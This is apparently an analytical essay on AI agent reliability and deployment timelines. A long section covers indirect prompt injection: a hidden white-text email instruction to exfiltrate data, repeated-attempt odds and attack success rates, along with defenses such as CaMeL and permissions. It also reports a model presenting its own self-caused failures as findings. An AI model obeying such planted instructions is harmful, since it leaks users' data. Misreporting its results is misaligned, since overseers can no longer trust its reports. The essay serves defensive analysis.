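If a task has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each one 82% of the time, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one 93% of the time. In practice, the drop is smaller because failures cluster in the harder tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 met 77.9% of requirements on average but met all of them in only 41.7% of tasks, which is the drop that would be expected if each task had three or four independent requirements.

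Automatic tests can also omit requirements. This is the most likely explanation for METR's finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. For example, code can work but be hard to maintain, and monthly accounts can show the right profit but include no notes for the auditor to follow.

Software maintainers built FrontierCode to check qualities that tests can miss. Its graders consider correctness and tests, but also whether a change stays within the scope of the request and follows the project's conventions. Mercor lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where passing the software's tests is enough, and at 54.6% on a 150-task edition of FrontierCode. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so stricter grading may account for only part of the gap.

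### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has come closer than most to grading agents as an employer would. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

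In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report how Epoch scored AI models' work against the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% meant that the model could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analyzing a data center.

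The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one October experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. In November's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a concern for any business that plans to have an agent review its own work.

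Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reaches a similar view after using Fable 5.2 before its launch. Mollick still sees important gaps within many tasks, but thinks they are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. These gaps probably also take longer to review, since a reviewer can spot a wrong sum more quickly than a badly chosen experiment.

The finding that "none met the standard" is less discouraging than it sounds. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once models master them tends to leave the ones they fail. The test was also small and run at one organization, with only one attempt per task, so luck may have affected the results.

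Failed work can still save time if someone can repair it. Suppose the bookkeeping office pays $5 for the agent, $15 for the review and $60 for a bookkeeper to do the whole job, and the cost of repairs is proportional to the share of requirements the agent missed. If the agent meets 82% of the requirements, each job costs about $31, compared with $80 if the bookkeeper has to start again. But Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements. If the missing 18% takes most of the bookkeeper's time, much of the saving disappears.

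### How far other fields lag behind coding

METR compared time horizons in several fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If agents' horizon in accounting is G times shorter than in software, and both double every D months, accounting reaches software's present level after

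D × log₂(G) months

Even if the length of tasks agents can complete grows as fast in other fields as in software, those fields may not reach software's current level soon. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gap means a lag of one year, a hundredfold gap two years, and a thousandfold gap three. If task length in accounting doubles only every seven months, agents would need nearly four years to close a hundredfold gap to software's current level.

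Some forecasters expect the lag to be short because they think developers are improving one general ability. Coding also helps agents do other kinds of work, since an agent that can program can write a script to match 3,000 transactions instead of clicking through them. The rapid gains on APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index fit this view, since much of the work they test has little to do with software development.

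GDPx adds some evidence from tasks that developers had little time to train on. SemiAnalysis released the test on November 1, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%. By November 26, newly released models had raised the best score to 19.3%. This suggests that general improvements carried over to these tasks, unless the developers had already bought similar ones for training.

Others think each field needs its own training data, tests and software connections. They can point to models whose strengths differ by field. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) shows that the model led Mercor's software engineering test by 20 points in June but trailed Gemini 3.5 Flash by about nine points in both banking and consulting. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1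 in software engineering. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx overall but call it bad at software engineering.

These differences are real but don't imply long delays. Anthropic trailed in consulting, but three months later it had a model within two points of the lead on Mercor's consulting tasks. The comparison on GDPx is also harder to interpret because safety systems block some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment.

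Training on a field's own tasks seems to help. Backlist (2026) reposted a statement from Mercor that such training raised an open-weight model's pass rate on APEX-Agents from 5% to 25%. Mercor has a reason to publicize this result, because it sells more than 50,000 training tasks in over 30 fields. Rising scores on APEX-Agents could therefore mean either that the leading models have become better at work in general or that their developers have bought many training tasks in banking and law.

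Lower scores on newly written tasks also suggest, though only weakly, that agents perform worse on unfamiliar work. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3% on GDPval's public tasks and 75.8% on tasks that Mercor added. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, its score falls from 83.5% on the public tasks to 47.5% on Mercor's. Developers may have trained on material close to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder.

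Agents' performance drops most clearly when they work in an unfamiliar company. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code from real businesses, including each company's own rules on billing, tax and similar matters. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%, compared with 96.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code. The Real-SWE Benchmark has only ten tasks, so a few unusually hard ones could explain much of the difference. Still, both tests involve programming, so the drop can't come from a lack of coding data.

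The scaffold may also affect performance. OpenAI's Astra completed 16 of MBABench's 101 spreadsheet tasks in Codex and eight in ChatGPT. The difference could be chance, but if it holds up, a better scaffold doubled the same model's score.

The evidence suggests that professional skills transfer between fields faster than access and local knowledge do. A new model may be better at determining when to count the coffee firm's revenue, but someone will still have to give it a login for the firm's bank and details of the auditor's request. At that point, many of the delays are the organizational ones that slow any new software.

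A trial could show how much of this preparation better models make unnecessary. Thirty small companies could each have an agent attempt one month's accounts four times: using only the screen, with working API connections added, with a page of the company's unwritten rules added, and with both added. Accountants would grade the results without knowing which setup produced them, and the companies would repeat the trial with each major model release. If the agent using only the screen caught up with the others over a year, better models would be replacing the preparation. If it improved but stayed as far behind, each company would still have to set up connections and write down its rules before it could rely on the agent.

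Forecasters could track agents' scores in occupations for which hardly anyone sells training tasks. If those scores rise within a few months of scores in banking and law, the improvement is probably general. If they stay low until a company builds a dataset and then jump, deployment dates depend partly on which fields are large enough to justify the expense of building one. Accounting almost certainly is, since every company needs it, but agents might reach a specialty with a few thousand practitioners much later.

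## Attacks on agents through what they read

The connections that let an agent close the coffee firm's accounts also expose it to strangers, because it reads the firm's email and anyone can send the firm an email. If the agent follows instructions in a message, the sender can use the agent's access to the bank and the customer records without stealing a password.

These attacks are called prompt injection, and they can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the person using the model tries to override its developer's rules. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads while working for someone else. Indirect attacks matter more for unattended agents, because the attacker doesn't need an account and the user may never see the text.

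### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The scaffold puts the developer's rules, the user's request and the results of every tool call into one prompt. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the developer and the user. But the model computes keys and values for a sentence in a stranger's email the same way it does for the user's request, and attention can give most of the weight to either. Training makes the model likely to ignore instructions in the email, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

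Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that language models have no such separation, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

An agent also cannot ignore every request in outside text. An invoice that says to pay by Friday is an instruction from an outsider, but the office that receives it wants its agent to act on it. The model has to judge which requests its user would want it to follow. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The difficulty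 of judging outside requests may explain the difference.

### A harmless test at the coffee firm

Suppose the coffee firm hires someone to test its agent. The tester emails an ordinary question about a grinder and adds, in white text on a white background, a request for any AI assistant to send the staff lunch rota to the tester's address. The owner then asks the agent to summarize the inbox. If the attack works, the agent sends the rota, writes a good summary and mentions nothing unusual.

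The attack works only if the agent has access to private data, reads outside content and can send messages. With a customer list instead of the rota, it would be a serious breach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a similar example and notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. In 2025, a real case came to light in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A flaw named EchoLeak could leak data without the user doing anything, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

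Removing any one of the three ingredients stops this particular attack, but this is hard to do because an agent that can open web pages can also send information out in the addresses it requests. Outside text can also reach an agent through its saved notes. Even summaries that a model writes for itself aren't entirely safe. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, describes a report in which OpenAI found that some models in training had put injections aimed at themselves into the summaries that replace a long history.

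### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability x, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − x)^k

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and above 99.99% after 1,000. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a defense that stops 99% of attacks may only delay an attacker who keeps trying.

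Real attempts aren't independent. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated software through the screen without extra safeguards. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success, but the measured figure was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. Attacks must have failed almost every time in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. The formula therefore overstates how often repeated attempts succeed across all situations, but an attacker who can identify the weak ones can target only those.

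### Why a good average doesn't limit the loss

The bookkeeping office's formulas used the agent's average success rate on the jobs that normally arrive. Suppose the agent always mishandles one odd kind of email, which makes up one in 10,000 of the office's usual emails. In ordinary use the agent looks 99.99% reliable. An attacker who discovers the flaw will send only that kind of email, and the attack will work every time. Princeton's tests with typos and failed tool calls are little help in measuring this risk, because such accidents aren't chosen to exploit an agent's weakest point.

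The attacker also chooses the size of the loss. An accidental duplicate payment might cost the office $1,000, whereas an attacker will ask for the largest payment the agent can make. Cross cites an IBM estimate that breaches from prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. A small office would surely lose less, but at that cost, one breach in about 107,000 jobs would cancel the savings of $55 per job.

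The number of attacks also varies with how much money the agent can pay out. Suppose one malicious email in 500 succeeds. If the agent can pay out $50,000, each email earns its sender $100 on average, which is a strong incentive to send more. If the agent can pay out only $50, each email earns ten cents on average, and most criminals would choose other targets.

### What attackers achieved in public tests

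The largest test of 2025 was a public red-teaming competition, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or on about 3% of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, also reports attack success rates near 100% across a wide range of models and scenarios. Both figures can be true because an attacker with a 3% chance per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

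*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defenses against adaptive attackers, who know the defense and adjust to it. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had mostly used a fixed list of old attacks, so they didn't measure how well the defenses would withstand attacks designed to beat them.

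That study included a contest for human attackers, covering ten models and five defenses. It took place in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents do office-style tasks while reading material that contains attacks. A contestant's attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The stricter rule is more realistic for theft, because a user whose task is finished has less reason to check the logs.

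By early 2026 attackers had to work harder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on another public competition, which covered 41 kinds of harmful behavior in programming, tool use and screen use. The organizers built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, with up to nine for each combination of model and behavior. Some combinations had none because no attack had succeeded.

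### Attack success rates in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own automated test, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of what it was. Cheaper models are less resistant. Cross gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, the everyday model, which means it fails about 14 times as often as Astra. A business that saves money by using the cheaper model to read its email, where these attacks can arrive, accepts that higher failure rate.

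Outsiders' tests give worse results than OpenAI's own. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. With 15 attempts, attackers had an 8.5% chance of success, averaged over the kinds of harm. The failure rate in OpenAI's tests would imply a chance of about 3% over 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan's attacks had all worked on some model before, which probably explains part of the difference.

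PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is the other main comparison, and it includes Google's Gemini 4 models. PromptArmor, which sells security services, planted attacks in GDPval's professional tasks, modeled on ones its staff had found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

| Test | Model | Attempts per case | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
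| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| FrontierBreach | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 2.4% |
| FrontierBreach | Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 4.3% |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 10.0% |
| FrontierBreach | Kimi K3 | 5 | 31.4% |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 33.3% |
| FrontierBreach | Grok 4.5 | 5 | 91.4% |

The top four models' scores on FrontierBreach have margins of error of two to four points, so their exact order is uncertain. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort. It also has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. Still, the differences between the best models and the rest are far too large to be due to chance.

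The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra also looks real, because the attack success rate fell by a factor of three on Gray Swan's attacks and by a factor of four on PromptArmor's, which came from a different source. Gray Swan's benchmark alone would leave room for doubt. The organizers of the early-2026 competition gave participating developers the full data on attacks against their own models, and a developer that trained on such data would score better without being much safer against new attacks.

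Anthropic measures attacks separately in programming, tool use, screen use and web browsing, and calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark. The setting can matter more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6, which often failed to resist attacks when it used a screen, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained programming environment. In a broader programming test, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

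### Training and filters lower the odds

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps producing new prompt injections. The model learns to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task. Users give up very little, since a well-trained model reads the same emails and does the same jobs as before. But the training doesn't guarantee protection, because somebody may find an attack different enough from those in training to succeed.

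A filter is a separate program, often another language model, that looks for injections in an agent's input or suspicious actions in its output. In the screen tests on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That reduction is useful, but the remaining risk is too high for an office to let an agent make payments unattended.

Filters also stop some harmless emails. Suppose the office receives 10,000 emails, one of which is an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly stops 1% of harmless emails. It will hold about 100 harmless emails for every attack it catches. Either an employee reads them all, or the office loosens the filter and lets more attacks through.

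### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to restore the separation that databases have. It uses two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Suppose the bookkeeping office tells its agent to pay the invoice that a chair supplier emailed this morning.

The first model receives only that request. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment. The second model reads the email and fills in the two values, but has no tools. If the email also contains a request for a copy of the office's ledger, the system doesn't send it, because the program has no step for doing so and the second model can't add one.

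This leaves the values themselves open to attack, since the email could contain a thief's account number. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how that system handles this. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it passes the call and the labels to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". The office could write a policy that allows payments only to account numbers from its register of suppliers. The interpreter would then block the payment to the thief, even if the email had fooled both models.

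CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan or send data where a policy forbids it, provided that the interpreter has no bugs and the policies are right. It doesn't guarantee that the text is true. A dishonest supplier could still email a bill for 14 chairs after delivering 12, as it could with a human bookkeeper.

CaMeL made agents only slightly less useful in tests. Its developers reported that an agent with the defense completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that it was much more secure than filtering tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt, and expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

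I suspect this defence limits agents more on the jobs businesses most want to hand over. Planning in advance works much better for paying an invoice than for an open-ended investigation. If the agent revises its plan after reading an email, the email has influenced the plan, and the guarantee weakens. Someone also has to write policies for payments, email, file sharing and so on. A policy that is too strict will block real work, and one that is too loose will let attacks through.

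### Permissions and people

Narrow permissions are a cruder defense but often a better one. If the scaffold can't send email, no injection can make it do so. If the bank caps the agent's payments at $50 each and $500 a day, an attacker can't take more than $500 in a day. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, as long as the agent can't change its own permissions. However, they also reduce the work the agent can do. If an assistant can read email but not send it, a person has to send the replies.

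Requiring a person to confirm an action lets the agent keep the ability to take it, but slows it down. How well this works depends on which part of the system enforces it. OpenAI's confirmation policy is a set of written instructions that tell the model when to pause for approval. In tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy cut unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by GPT-6 Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. It didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. These tests weren't injection attacks, but they suggest that a model that fails to ask when it is confused could also fail to ask when an attacker tells it that the owner has already agreed. A scaffold that holds every payment to a new account for approval doesn't rely on the model to ask.

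The person approving an action also has to check it properly. Experienced users of Claude Code often stop approving each action, and someone who approves 200 requests in an afternoon probably reads few of them. Asking for approval less often helps. If one job in 20 involves a new account, and a phone call to confirm it costs $10, the office spends an average of 50 cents a job and keeps nearly all of its $55 saving.

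### Whether the problem has to be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved, which is much the same conclusion the National Cyber Security Centre reached. The US government's request for comments on agent security, quoted in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), warned that security problems could hold back widespread adoption.

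But OpenAI kept selling agents that read email, and its comparison with scams suggests why. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes technical details that the company published in March. OpenAI had come to see injection less as a matter of filtering bad input and more as the kind of trickery that criminals use on employees. Companies have never stopped their staff from falling for fake invoices. They limit what each employee can do alone, watch for odd payments and accept some losses. Banks do the same with card fraud. On this view, an agent needs a low enough rate of failure and a low enough cost per failure, and perfection is beside the point. (Lang also reports that sophisticated attacks succeeded about half the time before countermeasures came into play, so OpenAI was plainly not relying on the model alone.)

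The comparison with an accountant is imperfect because a criminal can rehearse an attack on an agent in private. The criminal can rent the same model, try different tricks until one works, and then use it on every company that runs that model. With an accountant, the criminal usually gets only a few tries, and each failure may raise the alarm. A thousand copies of an agent might also fall for the same email on the same morning, which a thousand accountants would not do. The losses could then arrive together, making them much harder to insure than losses spread over time.

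Defenders also have some advantages. The attacker doesn't know the office's prompt, tools or limits, so an attack that worked in testing may fail against the real agent. Developers can watch for attacks across all their customers and retrain a model against a new trick, whereas each accountant has to learn about it separately.

The fraud view holds when the expected loss per job is small compared with what the agent saves. Suppose an attack arrives with one job in 100, succeeds 0.21% of the time, and can take at most $1,000. The office loses about two cents a job, which it would hardly notice. If instead 8.5% of attacks succeed and each takes $50,000, the office loses $42.50 a job, most of what the agent saves. Better models have moved many businesses toward the first case, and a spending limit immediately moves them further. For an office that has to make large payments to new accounts,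 the attack success rate has to fall a long way, and attackers will be working to raise it.

By late 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI published Astra's remaining failures alongside its improvements, and Anthropic still listed prompt injection among its highest priorities for agents. I agree with the National Cyber Security Centre that current models can't be guaranteed to resist these attacks, and with OpenAI that many businesses don't need that guarantee.

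### Which uses this delays

The longest delays are for unattended agents that combine all three ingredients and can do serious damage. Examples include an assistant that reads a company's whole mailbox and replies to strangers, an agent that browses the open web while logged in to its owner's accounts, and one that pays new suppliers from emailed invoices. Even a model that made no errors on ordinary inputs would not be enough for these agents, because attackers could still manipulate it through what it reads.

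Removing one of the ingredients an attack needs shortens the delay to deployment. A research agent that reads the open web but has no private data can't leak any, although a planted page could distort its report. The refund shop's agent reads messages from strangers, but if it can only refund up to $50 to the card that paid for the order, a successful trick gets the customer at most an undeserved $50 refund. DBS's agents may read documents that a borrower supplied, but a person still does the final analysis of the loan.

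Prompt injection poses little risk to agents that work on closed internal data. Duke Energy's agents, for example, coordinate simulations of the company's own grid, so an outsider would have to break into the company before planting any text. Agents that reorganize a company's own code in a restricted environment are nearly as safe, unless they download outside packages or read bug reports from the public.

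Fewer jobs are closed than their owners may think. Every customer who pays the coffee firm by transfer can type a message into the reference field, and the agent reads that message on the firm's bank statement, even though the statement looks like internal data.

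## How each technical change would move deployment dates

An agent that completes half of its jobs of some kind today may complete 99% of them later, and METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how much later. The calculation is the one that gave accounting's lag behind software. If an agent's 50% horizon is R times as long as its horizon at a stricter rate, and both double every D months, a job that the agent can now do half the time reaches the stricter rate after

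D × log₂(R) months

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon and, based on METR's curve, about 280 times as long as its 99% horizon. Those ratios equal 2.5 and 8.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently, the success rate on a given job would rise from 50% to 80% in about 9 months and to 99% in about 29 months. If it doubles every seven months, as METR reported in March 2025, those increases would take about 17 and 57 months.

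The formula assumes that R stays the same as models improve. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long, although Nguyen and Fithian found that some are much easier than others. Finally, it assumes that a business's jobs resemble METR's tidy software tasks, but most don't.

### One job, one change at a time

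A business might want a 99% success rate on a job that takes a person eight hours. That rate is slightly above the 98.6% at which the bookkeeping office would stop reviewing its $1,000 job. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in September 2026, roughly the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, the 99% horizon is about 8.5 minutes. It would have to grow 56-fold to reach eight hours, which takes 5.8 doublings, or 21 months at the recent pace. Agents would then be ready for the job in June 2028.

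The table changes one input at a time. It is an illustration of how the inputs work, and the dates aren't forecasts.

| Change | Months from September 2026 | Date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | June 2028 | |
| Horizon doubles every 2 months | 12 | September 2027 | 9 months earlier |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 41 | February 2030 | 20 months later |
| Steeper success curve (β of 1 instead of 0.81) | 16 | January 2028 | 5 months earlier |
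| Checks catch four failures in five | 10 | July 2027 | 11 months earlier |
| Horizon on untidy work is 5.7 times shorter | 30 | March 2029 | 9 months later |
| Horizon on untidy work is 33 times shorter | 39 | December 2029 | 18 months later |
| Attackers can still misdirect the agent | no answer | when defenses are good enough, if that is later | unknown |

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies the effect of every other factor. A 33-fold gap between tidy and untidy work adds 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but 35 months if it doubles every seven. The slow trend and the 33-fold gap together push the date to January 2033, while a two-month doubling time combined with the better checks brings it forward to March 2027. Two forecasters who agree on what today's best model scored could therefore differ by almost six years on the deployment date for the same job.

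A steeper curve would help bring deployment forward even if the longest tasks an agent can manage got no longer. With a β of 1, the 50% horizon is only 99 times as long as the 99% horizon. A developer might reach that slope by eliminating the occasional failures on very easy tasks, roughly as Barry simulated with Claude Opus 4.6's results.

Error checks would let the business deploy 11 months earlier because the agent itself would need only a 95% success rate. The checks would stop four-fifths of its failures, so only 1% of all jobs would fail undetected. With a discrimination score of 0.75, the best on Princeton's dashboard, catching that many failures would also mean flagging about 45% of the successes, if the confidence scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. People would then still have to look at nearly half the jobs. At a score of 0.90, the checks would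 flag about 17% of the successes.

The 33-fold gap is Naam's estimate for work inside OpenAI, and the smaller gap assumes that half of those doublings are an artifact. Naam also compares OpenAI's internal 80% horizon with a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. The benchmark-based figure is 133 times as long, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks inside OpenAI may be impossible. If one in ten were, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to score 80% overall, and no agent could reach 99%.

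In the last row, a longer horizon doesn't help, so the deployment date depends on better defenses or tighter limits on what the agent can pay. A longer horizon also doesn't make up for missing information. An agent that nobody has told about a supplier's odd billing will still make mistakes with that supplier's bills.

The model can be checked against a shorter job. For a ten-minute refund, it predicts that the best agents will reach 99% in October 2026. Some companies let agents settle simple complaints alone, but many still keep people in the process. Including the 33-fold gap moves the date to April 2028, which seems to fit businesses' current behavior better, though their caution may have other causes.

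When an agent's 99% horizon reaches eight hours, its 50% horizon is about 2,250 hours, more than a working year. Cotra doubts that time horizons mean much at such lengths, because very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Most large software projects are closer to a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But to the extent that it does, the 50% horizon could rise quickly to a year while careless mistakes on one-day jobs stayed as common as before. R would then grow, and the formula would give dates that are too early.

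### What published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its first model used METR's 80% horizon, so, like the lag formula, it depended on the doubling time and how much further the horizon has to grow.

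*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that, within three months, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026. Getting from there to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings. At a steady four months each, they would last until October 2029, so the forecast of mid-2028 holds only if the doublings speed up. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, 11 doublings take 27 months and end in May 2028. If each takes 10% longer, they take 74 months and end in April 2032. Eleven data points a few months apart would hardly be enough to distinguish these cases.

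This sensitivity was one reason for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. Kwa found that the AI Futures Project's setting for whether successive doublings get easier could move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note has eight parameters where that model has 33, and it doesn't use time horizons at all. It estimates f, the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, as

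f = 1/(1 + (E/x)^v)

where x is effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software), E is the level at which AI automates half the work, and v controls how quickly more compute turns into more automation. The curve has the same shape as METR's success curve, and it has the same long tail. To go from 50% to 99%, x has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor could be anywhere from about a thousand to 240 million. In the note, software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. If both rates held, the last stretch would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

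In the full model, automation speeds up research, but each further software improvement is harder to find. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact year, but expects AI researchers better than any human to exist before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

By August the AI Futures Project also doubted forecasts based on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder required an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to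 double 4.2 times, from 1 to 19, which puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

The forecast's weak point is its assumed starting speed-up of 2. METR's second trial with developers, which was unreliable, gave raw speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks the true figure was higher. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the milestone by nearly a year. Employees who reported a fourfold speed-up in an Anthropic survey were probably too optimistic. The three forecasters shared a model and most of their evidence, but their overall medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

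### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts based on a steady trend were mostly too slow in 2026. In March, Cotra raised the January forecast of year-end task length from 24 hours to over 100 hours. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours in September, the best model would reach about 80 hours by the end of December, between the two forecasts. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculated in April that a doubling time of six or seven months would bring week-long tasks some time in 2027, but they arrived by the autumn of 2026.

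Forecasters who expected a sudden jump did worse in 2025. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* finding reasonably strong arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would lead to an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the estimate to 75%. At that pace, a development the scenario places two years ahead would take two years and eight months.

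A broader review, Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had guessed that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Mathematics is among the easiest kinds of work to verify, so a miss of that size is better evidence about progress on easily checked tasks than about progress on work such as processing invoices.

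Revenue is a closer measure of deployment. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. But agents bring in revenue whether or not customers review their work, so revenue doesn't measure how many customers have stopped checking it.

In June 2025, Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That deadline is still a year away. VentureBeat's respondents reported failures in front of customers, which is consistent with many cancellations, but a company may keep a project after a failure. Gartner also expected agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, so it wasn't predicting that agents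 would fail overall. A company that gives up on a 2025 agent may well start again with a better model.

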